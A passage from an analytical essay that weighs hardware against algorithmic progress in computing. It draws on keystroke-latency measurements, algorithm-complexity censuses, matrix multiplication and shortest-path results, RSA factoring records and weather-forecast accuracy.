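Even if software has improved at a comparable rate, people may name the speed of the machine partly because hardware progress is easy to state. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth (1995) could say in one sentence that the power of Intel processors rose 335-fold between 1978 and 1993, while their price roughly tripled. It would be hard to write such a sentence about the algorithms in a word processor. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods.

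A faster processor also speeds up nearly every program on the machine, while a better sorting method helps only programs that sort. Buyers can read a processor's clock rate on the box and compare it with last year's, but most users never learn that an update included a better sorting method.

Reviewers and manufacturers reinforce the habit by measuring throughput. The programmer Dan Luu writes in *input lag* (2017) that almost any mainstream review site publishes throughput figures. He had heard from people who work on phone processors that they test their designs on standard benchmarks only weakly related to how quickly a phone responds. After he published response times for terminals (programs for typing commands), some of their developers found and removed delays.

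Another reason not to read "speed" as "hardware" is that a better algorithm also makes a computer seem faster. If a spreadsheet that used to take a minute now takes a second, the user can't tell how much of the gain came from the chip and how much from the method. Someone who replaces the computer and the software together will probably credit the computer, since that is what they paid for. So even if most people in a survey answered "speed," that would not show that hardware had contributed more than algorithms.

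These explanations are plausible, but they come from reasoning about buyers and users. Researchers could test them by, for example, giving people a faster program on an old machine and asking what had changed.

### Faster processors, slower keystrokes

The best evidence against speed as the obvious change is that some computers became slower to respond. Luu felt that the computers he used in 2017 were slower than those of his childhood. He didn't trust this feeling, so he filmed computers with a high-speed camera and measured the time from when a key began to move to when the character had fully appeared on screen. Some of his results, rounded to the nearest 10 milliseconds, are below.

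| Computer | Year | Clock rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | 1 MHz | 60 ms |
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 1 MHz | 30 ms |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 5 MHz | 300 ms |
| iMac G4 (OS 9) | 2002 | 800 MHz | 70 ms |
| Custom PC, 165 Hz display | 2014 | 3.5 GHz | 50 ms |
| MacBook Pro | 2014 | 2.6 GHz | 100 ms |
| PowerSpec G405 (Linux, 60 Hz display) | 2017 | 4.2 GHz | 90 ms |
| PowerSpec G405 (Windows) | 2017 | 4.2 GHz | 200 ms |

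Until October 2017, no computer on sale could run a single sequence of instructions faster than the PowerSpec. Its clock rate was 4,200 times that of the Apple IIe, but when running Windows it took more than six times as long to show a letter. That delay is longer than the 190 milliseconds Luu gives for a packet of data to travel around the world.

The delays come from parts of the system that processor speed hardly affects. The Apple IIe checked its keyboard 556 times a second, while modern keyboards commonly do so 100 to 200 times. Its simple program then wrote the letter directly to the display memory. A modern operating system passes each keystroke between several programs, any of which may have to wait, and often holds two or three finished images in a queue before showing them. A higher refresh rate also shortens the delay. On the custom PC, going from 24 to 165 images a second cut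 it from 140 to 50 milliseconds. On the PowerSpec running Linux, a cheap video card that allowed 60 images a second instead of 30 cut it from 170 to 90 milliseconds.

People can notice differences of this size. In *Slow Software*, Ink & Switch estimates that users start to notice a delay after tapping a screen at about 70 milliseconds, though it knows of no study that establishes the same threshold for typing. By that standard, users would notice the delay on the PowerSpec but not on the Apple IIe.

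Luu's measurements show only that forty years of faster processors did not reliably produce faster responses. He tested whichever machines he came across, and the slowest computer in his table dates from 1986, so old machines were not always quick. An iPad Pro with a stylus matched the Apple IIe's 30 milliseconds, although that test measured scrolling, not typing. Most importantly, displaying one letter takes almost no computation, and the PowerSpec would finish a long calculation thousands of times faster than the Apple IIe.

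Software also used up much of the gain. Wirth recalled that around 1970 a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes, and a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, could fit into 32,000. By 1995 editors needed about a hundred times as much memory, and compilers needed megabytes. Wirth credited his colleague Martin Reiser with the rule that "software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster," which is now usually called Wirth's law.

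Taken literally, the law means that computers take longer to do the same work every year. That is false for many programs, such as those in the SPEC tests, which newer machines run much faster. Wirth introduced the rule as a joke and said that laws of this kind can be neither proved nor refuted. His figures also measure program size, not running time. He had better evidence that some of the growth in program size was unnecessary. Between 1986 and 1989, he and his colleague Jürg Gutknecht wrote an operating system called Oberon, whose core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200,000 bytes.

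Still, users received part of the hardware gain since 1973 as features, which they may not think of as speed. Wirth regarded overlapping windows and icons as decoration, but customers wanted them. Luu argues, more generously, that much of the complexity behind the delays lets programmers write general code and run many programs side by side.

### Networks and the productivity figures

Networks are also a strong candidate for the largest change. A 2023 computer with no connection would still calculate faster than anything available in 1973, but it couldn't send messages, make video calls or search the web, which account for much of what people do with computers. The records described above show the same accelerating growth in bandwidth as in calculation, and the patent estimates put network software ahead of semiconductors. But networks depend on fast chips to route data and on laser diodes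 to send it through optical fibre, so naming the internet as the largest change also gives some credit to better hardware.

Economic statistics also give reason to doubt that cheap computation mattered as much as its price suggests. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did pick up between 1995 and 2005, and reviews of the research give computing a major role, but productivity growth slowed again in many countries from the mid-2000s. In Britain, according to Coyle and Hampton, output per worker in the information and communication sector grew less than half as fast in 2008–2019 as in 1998–2007, although the sector remained the fastest-growing.

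Economists have answered Solow in two main ways. Some, including Robert Gordon, argue that digital inventions are less productive than the great inventions of the early twentieth century, or that digital invention has slowed. This view makes it harder to explain why firms keep adopting digital technology. Others, including Erik Brynjolfsson, reply that firms need years to retrain workers and reorganise before a new technology raises productivity. Coyle and Hampton lean toward the second view and conclude that computing power is "in no way the binding constraint" on productivity.

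Measurement error could explain part of the puzzle. If official statistics understate how quickly prices fall for a given quality, they also understate output. Coyle and Hampton cite an estimate that about 80% of US production of electronic equipment is valued with price indexes for which there is little research on how well they separate better quality from inflation. Thiel, who relies on the productivity data for his stagnation argument, acknowledged that people dispute their accuracy.

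Even perfect statistics would not show what changed most, because a huge fall in one price can have a small effect on the economy. If a firm spends 2% of its budget on computation, making computation free cuts the firm's costs by only 2%, unless it finds new uses for computation. Weak productivity growth is therefore compatible with a millionfold improvement in hardware, although it is evidence against the improvement's importance.

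### What an observer might name after 2023

Weinstein proposed his test more than three years before chatbots became widely used. It would give much the same answer today, since people mostly reach AI systems through screens, and removing the screens would remove those systems too. With the screens left on, a visitor from 1973 might well notice first that a machine can answer questions in ordinary language, and only later how fast it does so. Finding out whether people now think this way would require answers to the same question from before and after 2023. An answer of "AI" would not favour hardware over algorithms, because these systems need both very large amounts of computation and neural network training methods that nobody had in 1973.

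## Counting steps: how much better algorithms are on paper

Counting the steps an algorithm needs gives a measure of progress that does not depend on the machine. For a long time, researchers compared algorithms this way one problem at a time. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had contributed far more speed than better processors, but its data came only from linear programming, a type of optimisation. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to find out how typical such cases are.

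### From textbooks to yearly rates

They chose 11 fields of computer science, such as cryptography and bioinformatics, and took one widely used textbook per field for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. From these 57 books they drew 113 problems. They call a problem and all the algorithms that solve it exactly an algorithm family. Sorting by comparison, for example, is a family of 18 algorithms, including merge sort. In the textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they found 163 improvements on the families' first algorithms, an average of 1.44 per family.

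An algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case asymptotic complexity, meaning that the number of steps needed for the hardest inputs grows more slowly with input size. Halving the work on every input does not count, because the work still grows at the same rate. Saving memory or splitting the same work among several processors does not count either.

For a problem of size n, the improvement from algorithm i to algorithm j, and its average over t years, are:

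improvement = operations of i at size n ÷ operations of j at size n

yearly improvement = improvement^(1/t) − 1

For example, cutting an algorithm from n² steps to n steps is a 1,000-fold improvement at n = 1,000, or 41% a year over 20 years. Sherry and Thompson ignore years before 1940, because otherwise problems that the ancient Greeks worked on would seem to have improved by almost nothing a year.

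For hardware, they used SPECint scores from 1978 to 2017. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the study with slightly different results, estimates a 50,000-fold hardware gain since 1978, or about 32% a year.

### One problem at three sizes

The maximum subarray problem asks for the run of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the answer is 4, −1, 2, which adds up to 5. Ulf Grenander's first method, from 1977, tried every possible start and end and added up the numbers in between. There are about n²/2 such pairs with up to n numbers each, so the work grows as O(n³). He reduced this to O(n²) by reusing each sum, since moving the end one place along takes only one more addition. Michael Shamos then split the list in half, much as merge sort does, and reached O(n log n). In 1982 Jay Kadane found an O(n) method that reads the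 list once. At each number it either extends the best run ending one place earlier or starts a new run, whichever gives the larger sum, and it records the largest sum so far.

The whole improvement, from n³ to n, is a factor of n², so it depends heavily on the length of the list.

| Length of list | Reduction in steps | Average improvement per year, 1977–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million-fold | 39% |
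| 1 million | 1 trillion-fold | 93% |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸-fold | 168% |

All of the progress behind these averages came in the first five years, and every year since has lowered them. Starting from the 1977 method also makes algorithmic progress look larger. At a billion steps per second, that method would need 32 years for a list of a million numbers, so anyone with such a list would have looked for a better method immediately. Sherry and Thompson note that the first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method like this one.

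### Half the families hardly improved

Sherry and Thompson could calculate improvement rates for 110 algorithm families. The last column below compounds the median rate over fifty years. At 32% a year, hardware would improve about a million-fold in that time.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Median compounded over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
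| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 18-fold |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 1,100-fold |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 230,000-fold |

Families varied widely around the median. Just under half improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year (over elevenfold). In those fast-improving families, the first algorithm typically took exponential time, meaning that each additional item multiplies the work, and a later one took polynomial time, such as n³. One example is finding the best way to arrange items in a search tree. Donald Knuth replaced exponential time with O(n³) in 1971, and T. C. Hu and A. C. Tucker reached O(n log n) in the same year. If the naive method takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer making a billion steps per second would need 40 trillion years for 100 items, compared with a thousandth of a second for n³ steps. A yearly percentage describes such a change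 poorly, because a problem that was impossible to solve in practice became easy.

Sherry and Thompson treat a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, because no computer could run either on a large problem.

These results only partly support Barnett's claim that algorithms improved about as fast as hardware. For problems with a million items, 70% of algorithm families improved more slowly than hardware, and many of the rest improved far faster. The paper's introduction says that 30% to 43% of families matched or beat hardware on "moderate-sized problems", but this range leaves out the 18% for a thousand items and includes problems with a billion. The median family does not overtake hardware until problems reach about a trillion items.

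The larger gains also depend on hardware. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, better algorithms cut the number of steps by a factor of 15 with 100 items and about 4 million with 100 million items. The fastest computer of 1973 had 4 million bytes of memory, so it could not have held the larger collection. Users got much of the benefit of older discoveries only when machines became big enough, although Sherry and Thompson date the whole gain to the year of discovery.

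### The peak in the 1970s

Researchers found 23 new algorithm families in the 1970s and improved 34% of those already known. Both figures fell in later decades. Computation per dollar grew more slowly between 1975 and 1985 than in any other post-war decade and then accelerated, so algorithmic and hardware progress did not speed up and slow down together.

One explanation for the decline is that many algorithms can't be improved. For some problems, mathematicians have proved a lower bound, a number of steps that no algorithm can beat. According to Rome and colleagues, a survey by Emily Liu and others found that 64% of the problems already have an algorithm that matches the bound. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites the same survey but gives the share as "around half". By either figure, this kind of progress is over for a large part of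 the textbook problems. Sherry and Thompson also suggest that the remaining discoveries are harder to make or bring smaller gains, and that researchers moved to approximate methods.

### Poisson's equation: 24 doublings each

Poisson's equation gives, among other things, the electric potential around a set of charges. To solve it numerically, a programmer divides a cube into n × n × n cells and writes an equation relating each cell's value to those of its neighbours. With n = 64 there are 262,144 equations. Keyes (2008), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, lists four generations of methods for solving them. The step counts below ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms.

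| Year | Method | Growth in steps | Steps at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Gaussian elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion |
| 1950 | Successive over-relaxation | n⁴ log n | 100 million |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | n³·⁵ log n | 13 million |
| 1984 | Full multigrid | n³ | 262,144 |

Gaussian elimination removes the unknowns one by one. Over-relaxation starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects each cell using its neighbours, but corrections spread slowly across the cube, so a finer grid needs more sweeps. Multigrid also works on coarser grids, where a few sweeps can carry a correction from one side to the other. Each coarser grid has an eighth as many cells as the one before, so together they add only about a seventh to the work.

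Cutting the number of steps from n⁷ to n³ reduces the work by a factor of n⁴. For n = 64, that is about 17 million, or exactly 24 doublings. If hardware doubles every 18 months, it needs 36 years to improve as much, almost the 37 years from 1947 to 1984. Keyes (2012), in *Missing Mathematics for Extreme-scale CFD*, traces this comparison to a 1992 US government report. He adds that the algorithms alone reduce six months of computing to one second.

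The match depends on the choice of 64 cells along each edge. With 16 cells, algorithms contribute 16 doublings, and with 256 they contribute 32, while hardware still contributes 24. *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2003 report for the US Department of Energy that makes the same comparison, notes that algorithms matter more than hardware for larger problems. The hardware figure also comes from an assumed growth rate for transistor density, not from measured speed. Nordhaus's growth rates imply that computation per dollar rose about 700,000-fold, or 19 doublings, between 1947 and 1984.

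The comparison is much weaker evidence about the period since 1973 than it seems. More than 15 of the 24 algorithmic doublings came with the second method, in 1950. Only multigrid arrived after 1973, and its 48-fold gain at n = 64 is tiny compared with fifty years of hardware progress. No later method can improve on multigrid's rate of growth, because writing down an answer for every cell takes n³ steps.

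### The constants that the notation drops

Asymptotic complexity ignores constant factors, so it treats n steps and 4n steps as the same. If newer algorithms tended to have larger constants, Sherry and Thompson's rates would be too high. Only 11% of the papers in their database state a full step count, so they worked out the counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, mostly from the published descriptions. Counting sort, for instance, has four loops that each run n times, so it takes 4n steps. Including the constants made almost no difference to the size of the improvements. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants fell by 28% on average.

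This is good evidence that constants have little effect on the overall results, though they can matter for a single family. Grenander's first method needs about n³/6 additions, and Kadane's needs about three simple operations per number. Including these constants makes the gain 18 times smaller and, at n = 1,000, lowers the yearly rate from 39% to 30%, just below the rate for hardware instead of above it. Sherry and Thompson also warn that constants may matter more in the families they could not check, because a complicated algorithm is more likely to have both a large constant and no published count.

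Sherry and Thompson use matrix multiplication as their example. The school method for two matrices with N rows and N columns takes about N³ multiplications. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method whose work grows more slowly than N²·³⁷⁶, but its constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of it or its successors. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reduces the exponent to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs and improve them through repeated testing. The paper describes its reduction as comparable in size to most of the others since 1990. For matrices with a million rows, all the reductions since 1990 combined cut the work by about 6%, ignoring the constants.

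Researchers have also looked for savings on small matrices. Volker Strassen's method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48, but it requires complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed that requirement. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, mainly additions and subtractions.

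For a matrix of 16 ordinary numbers, 252 operations would be worse than the school method, which needs only 64 multiplications and 48 additions. The new method can help only when each of the 16 entries is itself a large block of numbers, because multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them. Even then, using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves 2% each time the method divides the matrix. The paper reports no measured improvement in running time.

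### Shortest paths after Dijkstra

Dijkstra's algorithm of 1959 finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other. It always goes next to the nearest point it has not yet dealt with, so it reaches the points in order of distance, which amounts to sorting them. Its best version takes O(m + n log n) steps for n points and m connections. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that calculates the distances without sorting all the points, in O(m log^(2/3) n) steps. This method was the first to beat the sorting limit on sparse networks with one-way connections.

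By step count, the new method's practical gain is small. If the constant factors are equal, it needs 2.8 times fewer steps than Dijkstra's algorithm on a network with a million points and a million connections. With three million connections it needs only about 4% fewer steps, and with five million it needs more.

Later improvements are even further from practice. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the growth for sparse networks to O(n √(log n log log n)). With equal constants, this formula gives fewer steps than the 2025 one only when the number of points has almost 300 digits. For networks with two-way connections, *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) improves on the previous best formula by about 16% at a million points. Under Sherry and Thompson's rules, each of these results would count as an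 improvement. They may matter a great deal to theorists, who for decades had seen no way to avoid sorting, but the formulas alone give a navigation company little reason to rewrite its software.

### Memory, and steps of unequal length

A step count also assumes that every step takes equally long. *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* describes a simulation of a methane flame in which better algorithms reduced the computation needed 10,000-fold, partly by using a fine grid only where the flame was. But the more complicated program did fewer operations per second and divided the work less evenly among the computer's processors.

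Fetching data from memory can take much longer than arithmetic, so Rome and colleagues repeated the census for memory use. They examined more than 800 algorithms for 118 problems and counted the working memory each one needs beyond its input and output. For nearly 80% of the problems, no later algorithm used less memory than the first. A likely reason is that there was little to save, since the best algorithms for 84% of the problems need working memory that grows no faster than the input. For the other 20%, where memory use did fall, it improved faster than the access speed of DRAM, and in most cases faster than DRAM capacity too.

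Access speed rose by only 3% a year, so outpacing it is not very impressive. Using less memory also doesn't necessarily mean fetching data less often, because a program can return to the same location many times. But the savings can determine whether a computer can run a calculation at all. On the cube with 64 cells per side, Gaussian elimination, the 1947 method, must store roughly n⁵ numbers, about a billion, while the three later methods store about n³, or 262,144. Gaussian elimination would therefore have exceeded the memory of any computer in 1973, regardless of running time.

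For 17% of the problems, the fastest algorithm is not the one that uses the least memory, and this share has been rising by about two percentage points a decade. A programmer who chooses the fastest algorithm for these problems may lose some of the gain to slow memory. Researchers have paid little attention to this, as only 14% of the papers that introduced the algorithms analysed memory use.

### Worst cases and approximate answers

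The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Every known exact algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, so by Sherry and Thompson's rules the problem has seen no effective progress. Researchers have nevertheless found the exact shortest route through 85,900 stops. According to Li and colleagues, this took 136 years of processor time and required analysis tailored to that set of stops. If the worst case were typical, no conceivable computer could have finished. Counting steps in the worst case avoids guessing which inputs people will have, but it misses progress on the inputs that come up in practice.

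The census also leaves out approximate methods. One such method for the travelling salesman problem takes O(n³) steps and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Li and colleagues say it can handle 100,000 stops in minutes, although n³ steps at a billion per second would take more than 11 days. If their claim is right and doesn't assume a much faster machine, the actual number of steps is again well below the worst-case formula.

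To see how common such gains are, Li and colleagues collected 332 approximation algorithms for the same 118 problems that Rome and colleagues used. Approximation has significantly benefited about a fifth of the problems. Between a quarter and a third of the problems that seem to require exponential time have a polynomial approximation. The share of problems solvable in linear time or better for very large inputs also rises, with the linear class alone growing from 35% to 43%. But when Li and colleagues converted the gains into yearly rates, 85% to 90% of problems showed no noticeable speedup over the best exact algorithm. Including approximation would therefore raise Sherry and Thompson's figures for a minority of families, in some cases enormously, but would not change the figure for the typical family.

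The number of approximate algorithms has kept growing since the 1970s, when work on exact ones peaked, so the later decline in Sherry and Thompson's data partly reflects a change in what researchers were looking for. Work on parallel algorithms, which divide a task among processors, peaked in the 1980s, and over half of the problems in a related survey have a parallel algorithm. The extra processors that supplied much of the hardware gain after 2005 help only with problems that have one, but Sherry and Thompson don't credit algorithms with any of that gain.

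Their census does not directly apply to neural networks, since it excludes tasks without an exactly defined answer, such as finding the edges in a photograph. Li and colleagues nevertheless expect many functions learned by neural networks to lack guaranteed accuracy, because the networks produce approximate answers and few textbook problems have approximations with such guarantees. That seems plausible, but a guarantee has to hold for the worst possible input, and a network without one could still be accurate on nearly all the inputs its users give it. Similarly, exact travelling salesman programs have solved problems that would take impractically long at the programs' worst-case running times.

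## Performance records: factoring, weather forecasts and fusion simulation

Step counts show how much work a better algorithm could save, while performance records show what people achieved in practice. Examples of such records are the largest number anyone has factored and the average error of a weather forecast. These records combine the effects of hardware and algorithms. The residual method removes the gain expected from hardware and attributes the rest to algorithms. *The Price of Progress* used this method for language models.

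Grace (2013) describes this method in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* and used it for some of the problems she studied. She wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Her six domains were logic solvers, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (mainly optimisation and scheduling) and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Algorithms therefore contributed roughly a third to a half of the total gains, measured in doublings.

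### Subtracting the hardware

Algorithms' contribution to progress in Go can be estimated by subtracting the gain expected from hardware from the total gain, though this calculation can easily go wrong. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a player with a 100-point lead wins about 65% of games. Grace cites experiments in which doubling a Go program's computation added roughly 100 points, with smaller gains for stronger programs. If hardware performance doubles every two years, it should add about 50 points a year. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s. That leaves 34 points, or 40%, for algorithms, close to Grace's estimate of about half.

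But Thompson and colleagues also found that the computing power used by Go programs has doubled about every year since 1990, faster than hardware progress alone would explain. At 100 points per doubling, computation should then have added nearly 100 points a year, which is more than the programs gained and would make the contribution of algorithms negative. That can't be right, because a new search method made Go programs much stronger in 2006. Part of the error comes from assuming a constant gain per doubling when the real gain shrinks. Still, the example shows that if we calculate the residual from the usual rate of hardware progress, we count extra spending on machines as algorithmic progress.

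Grace's range of 50 to 100% is a judgement about the six domains, not an average. She had no estimate of the hardware share for factoring or machine learning. Two other domains fall outside the range if hardware doubles every two years. Logic solvers, which gained 5 to 15% a year in competitions, improved only 14 to 40% as fast as hardware, while some optimisation solvers doubled in speed every year, twice the rate of hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the range "with low confidence".

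Grace also warned that the best-known problems may be the ones on which progress has been unusually fast (or slow). Her logic solver data support this, since surveys that chose their test problems afterwards showed much faster progress than the competitions did. She therefore put more trust in competitions and in problems singled out before the progress occurred. In a forum discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one commenter guessed that she had chosen her domains mostly because the data were easy to get. This would be a milder bias than choosing domains for their speed, but still a bias, because people are more likely to keep records where there is progress.

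### Forty quadrillion years

In August 1977, *Scientific American* published a challenge from the inventors of RSA, an encryption system that is secure only if nobody can factor very large numbers. Anyone who could split a published 129-digit number into its two prime factors could read a secret message and win $100. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years. He assumed a machine that could multiply two such numbers and take the remainder in a billionth of a second.

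*The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, whose title is the secret message, describes how Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored the 129-digit number in April 1994. The work took about eight months, with about 600 volunteers using more than 1,600 machines.

Rivest's imaginary machine was far faster than any computer Atkins and colleagues used. They estimate that the elliptic curve method, which Hendrik Lenstra discovered in 1985, would have needed about two months on that machine, and that the method they used might have needed less than a day. By this comparison, better methods account for the entire reduction.

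However, the original estimate of 40 quadrillion years was a poor baseline even in 1977. Atkins and colleagues suspect that Rivest miscounted the zeros and meant 4 quadrillion, though he could not remember how he had reached the figure. Soon after the estimate appeared, Rivest and his co-inventors published a formula for the number of operations needed by a faster method that already existed. For 129 digits it gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 19 years at a billion per second. The formula ignores some of the work, but most of the fall from 40 quadrillion years came from using a better estimate rather than from discoveries made after 1978.

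### Two sieves

The methods behind the later records use the difference of two squares to factor a number. For example, 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Few numbers can be factored so easily this way, so in the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik looked for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number.

Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, illustrates this by factoring 2,041. Subtracting 2,041 from the squares of 46, 47, 49 and 51 leaves 75, 168, 360 and 560. None of these is a square, but all four have only small prime factors, and their product is the square of 50,400. When divided by 2,041, the product of 46, 47, 49 and 51 leaves a remainder of 311, and 50,400 leaves 1,416. The difference between these remainders, 1,105, shares the factor 13 with 2,041, so 2,041 is 13 × 157.

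Almost all the work of factoring a large number is finding enough values with only small prime factors. Older programs tested each candidate by dividing it by one small prime after another. In 1981 Pomerance realised that a program could instead sieve a long row of candidates at once, because the multiples of each prime appear at regular intervals. This method, the quadratic sieve, reduced the expected number of steps from exp(√(2 ln n ln ln n)) to exp(√(ln n ln ln n)), where n is the number to factor. For a 129-digit number, removing the 2 cuts the steps by a factor of about 23 million.

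The number field sieve, which John Pollard proposed in 1988 for numbers of a special form and others soon extended to all numbers, uses more advanced algebra to make the candidates themselves smaller. Smaller numbers are more likely to have only small prime factors. The running times of the two sieves are:

quadratic sieve: exp((1 + o(1)) × (ln n)^(1/2) × (ln ln n)^(1/2))

number field sieve: exp((1.923 + o(1)) × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

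The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but nobody knows its value for numbers of practical size. Setting it to zero gives the following step counts.

| Digits | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Advantage of the number field sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.3× |
| 129 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2× |
| 240 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²³ | 170× |
| 250 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²³ | 260× |

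These numbers are rough. In 1996 a team factored a 130-digit number with the number field sieve in about 15% of the computer time that the quadratic sieve had taken for 129 digits, according to Pomerance, whereas the formulas predict no difference. Atkins and colleagues write that ignoring o(1) "hardly makes sense" as a way to count operations. They do use the formulas to extrapolate between numbers of similar length, which works better. Scaling up from a 120-digit number gave a prediction of 4,200 MIPS-years for the 129-digit one, and the real cost was about 4,000 to 6,000. (A MIPS-year is a year's work for a 1-MIPS machine.)

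### What the factoring records imply

Grace reports that the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222. *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at the French computer science laboratory LORIA, gives 232 digits for the last record before her report, set in December 2009. The computation used for records had grown about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress was due to hardware. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* (2017) puts the growth at 4.5 digits a year over roughly half a century and about 6 a year between 1988 and 2009, and also leaves the hardware share uncertain.

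In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) report factoring a 240-digit number in December 2019. The computation took about 1,000 core-years, or the work of one processor core for 1,000 years, on cores running at 2.1 billion ticks per second. The 129-digit number would have taken about 120 years on one Sparc 10, a 1994 workstation rated at 35 million instructions per second (MIPS). Using Grace's approximate conversion of one instruction per tick, each modern core is about 60 times as fast as the Sparc.

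Under the formula for the quadratic sieve, factoring a 240-digit number takes about 65 million times as many steps as factoring a 129-digit number. The team that factored the 240-digit number used about 8 times as much machine time as the 129-digit factorization took, on processors 60 times as fast, so it did about 500 times as much computation. This leaves a residual factor of 130,000 that the extra computation doesn't explain.

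| Source of the gain, 1994–2019 | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More machine time | 8 | 12% |
| Faster processors | 60 | 23% |
| Residual, credited to methods | 130,000 | 65% |

Modern cores often complete several instructions per clock cycle. If each core did ten times as much work as the conversion assumes, the residual would fall to 13,000 and its share to 53%. Hardware speed is hard to measure even for a single job. Atkins and colleagues calculate that factoring the 129-digit number would have taken 4,000 MIPS-years on the Sparc, almost 6,000 on a DEC workstation and 1,700 on an older Sun. The figures differ because sieving programs spend most of their time waiting for memory, while a MIPS rating measures the processor.

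Algorithms therefore seem to account for at least half of the improvement behind the 240-digit record, but this estimate depends on extrapolating the quadratic sieve's formula by 111 digits. In the table of step counts, the change of sieve gives only a 170-fold gain at 240 digits, far less than the residual. Improvements to the number field sieve explain some of the difference, and errors in the formulas could explain much of the rest.

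Better evidence about recent methods comes from a related calculation that Boudot and colleagues ran at the same time. They computed a discrete logarithm, which means finding the exponent x when the remainder of gˣ after division by a prime is known. Codebreakers use a version of the number field sieve for this too. On similar hardware, the most time-consuming stage took 25% less time than in the previous record, from 2016, although the new prime was about eight digits longer. According to the formula, the longer prime should take about 2.2 times as many steps. The team's methods were thus roughly three times as efficient, a gain of about 36% a year over three and a half years. This is about as fast as hardware has improved by some measures, and it came without a new sieve. Boudot and colleagues attribute it to careful choice of settings and to ideas that specialists had known for some time.

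The same team factored a 250-digit number in February 2020, and LORIA's list still had it as the record in January 2026. Records grew by only 1.8 digits a year between 2009 and 2020, more likely because fewer people tried than because hardware or algorithms had stalled. The prize competition that supplied many of the target numbers ended in 2007. Going from 232 to 250 digits takes six times as many steps, according to the formula, whereas ten years of hardware doubling every two years would supply a factor of 32. Still, nobody has replaced the number field sieve for numbers of this size. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* listed beating it, or one of the two older methods on the smaller numbers that suit them, as an open problem.

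The number field sieve also needs more memory than the quadratic sieve. In 1994, when the quadratic sieve was used, each volunteer's program took about 10 megabytes, and the final step involved a matrix with 569,466 rows. In 2019, with the number field sieve, the matrix had 282 million rows, and the team prepared it on a computer with 1.5 terabytes of main memory. The number field sieve was already about thirty years old, but nobody could use its large advantage at 240 digits until machines had enough memory to hold the data. The residual method attributes that advantage entirely to the algorithm.

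### Weather: a third of a degree per tenfold

Weather agencies divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how the air in each block affects its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of the blocks takes about eight times as much computation. According to Thompson and colleagues, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced the width of its blocks from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the outcome varies, which can multiply the computation by 50 to 100.

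Thompson and colleagues compared US temperature forecasts with the power of the weather agency's computers. The average error in forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. This steady progress required exponential growth in computing power. Each tenfold increase went with a reduction in error of about a third of a degree, so the whole improvement corresponds to between eight and nine tenfold increases.

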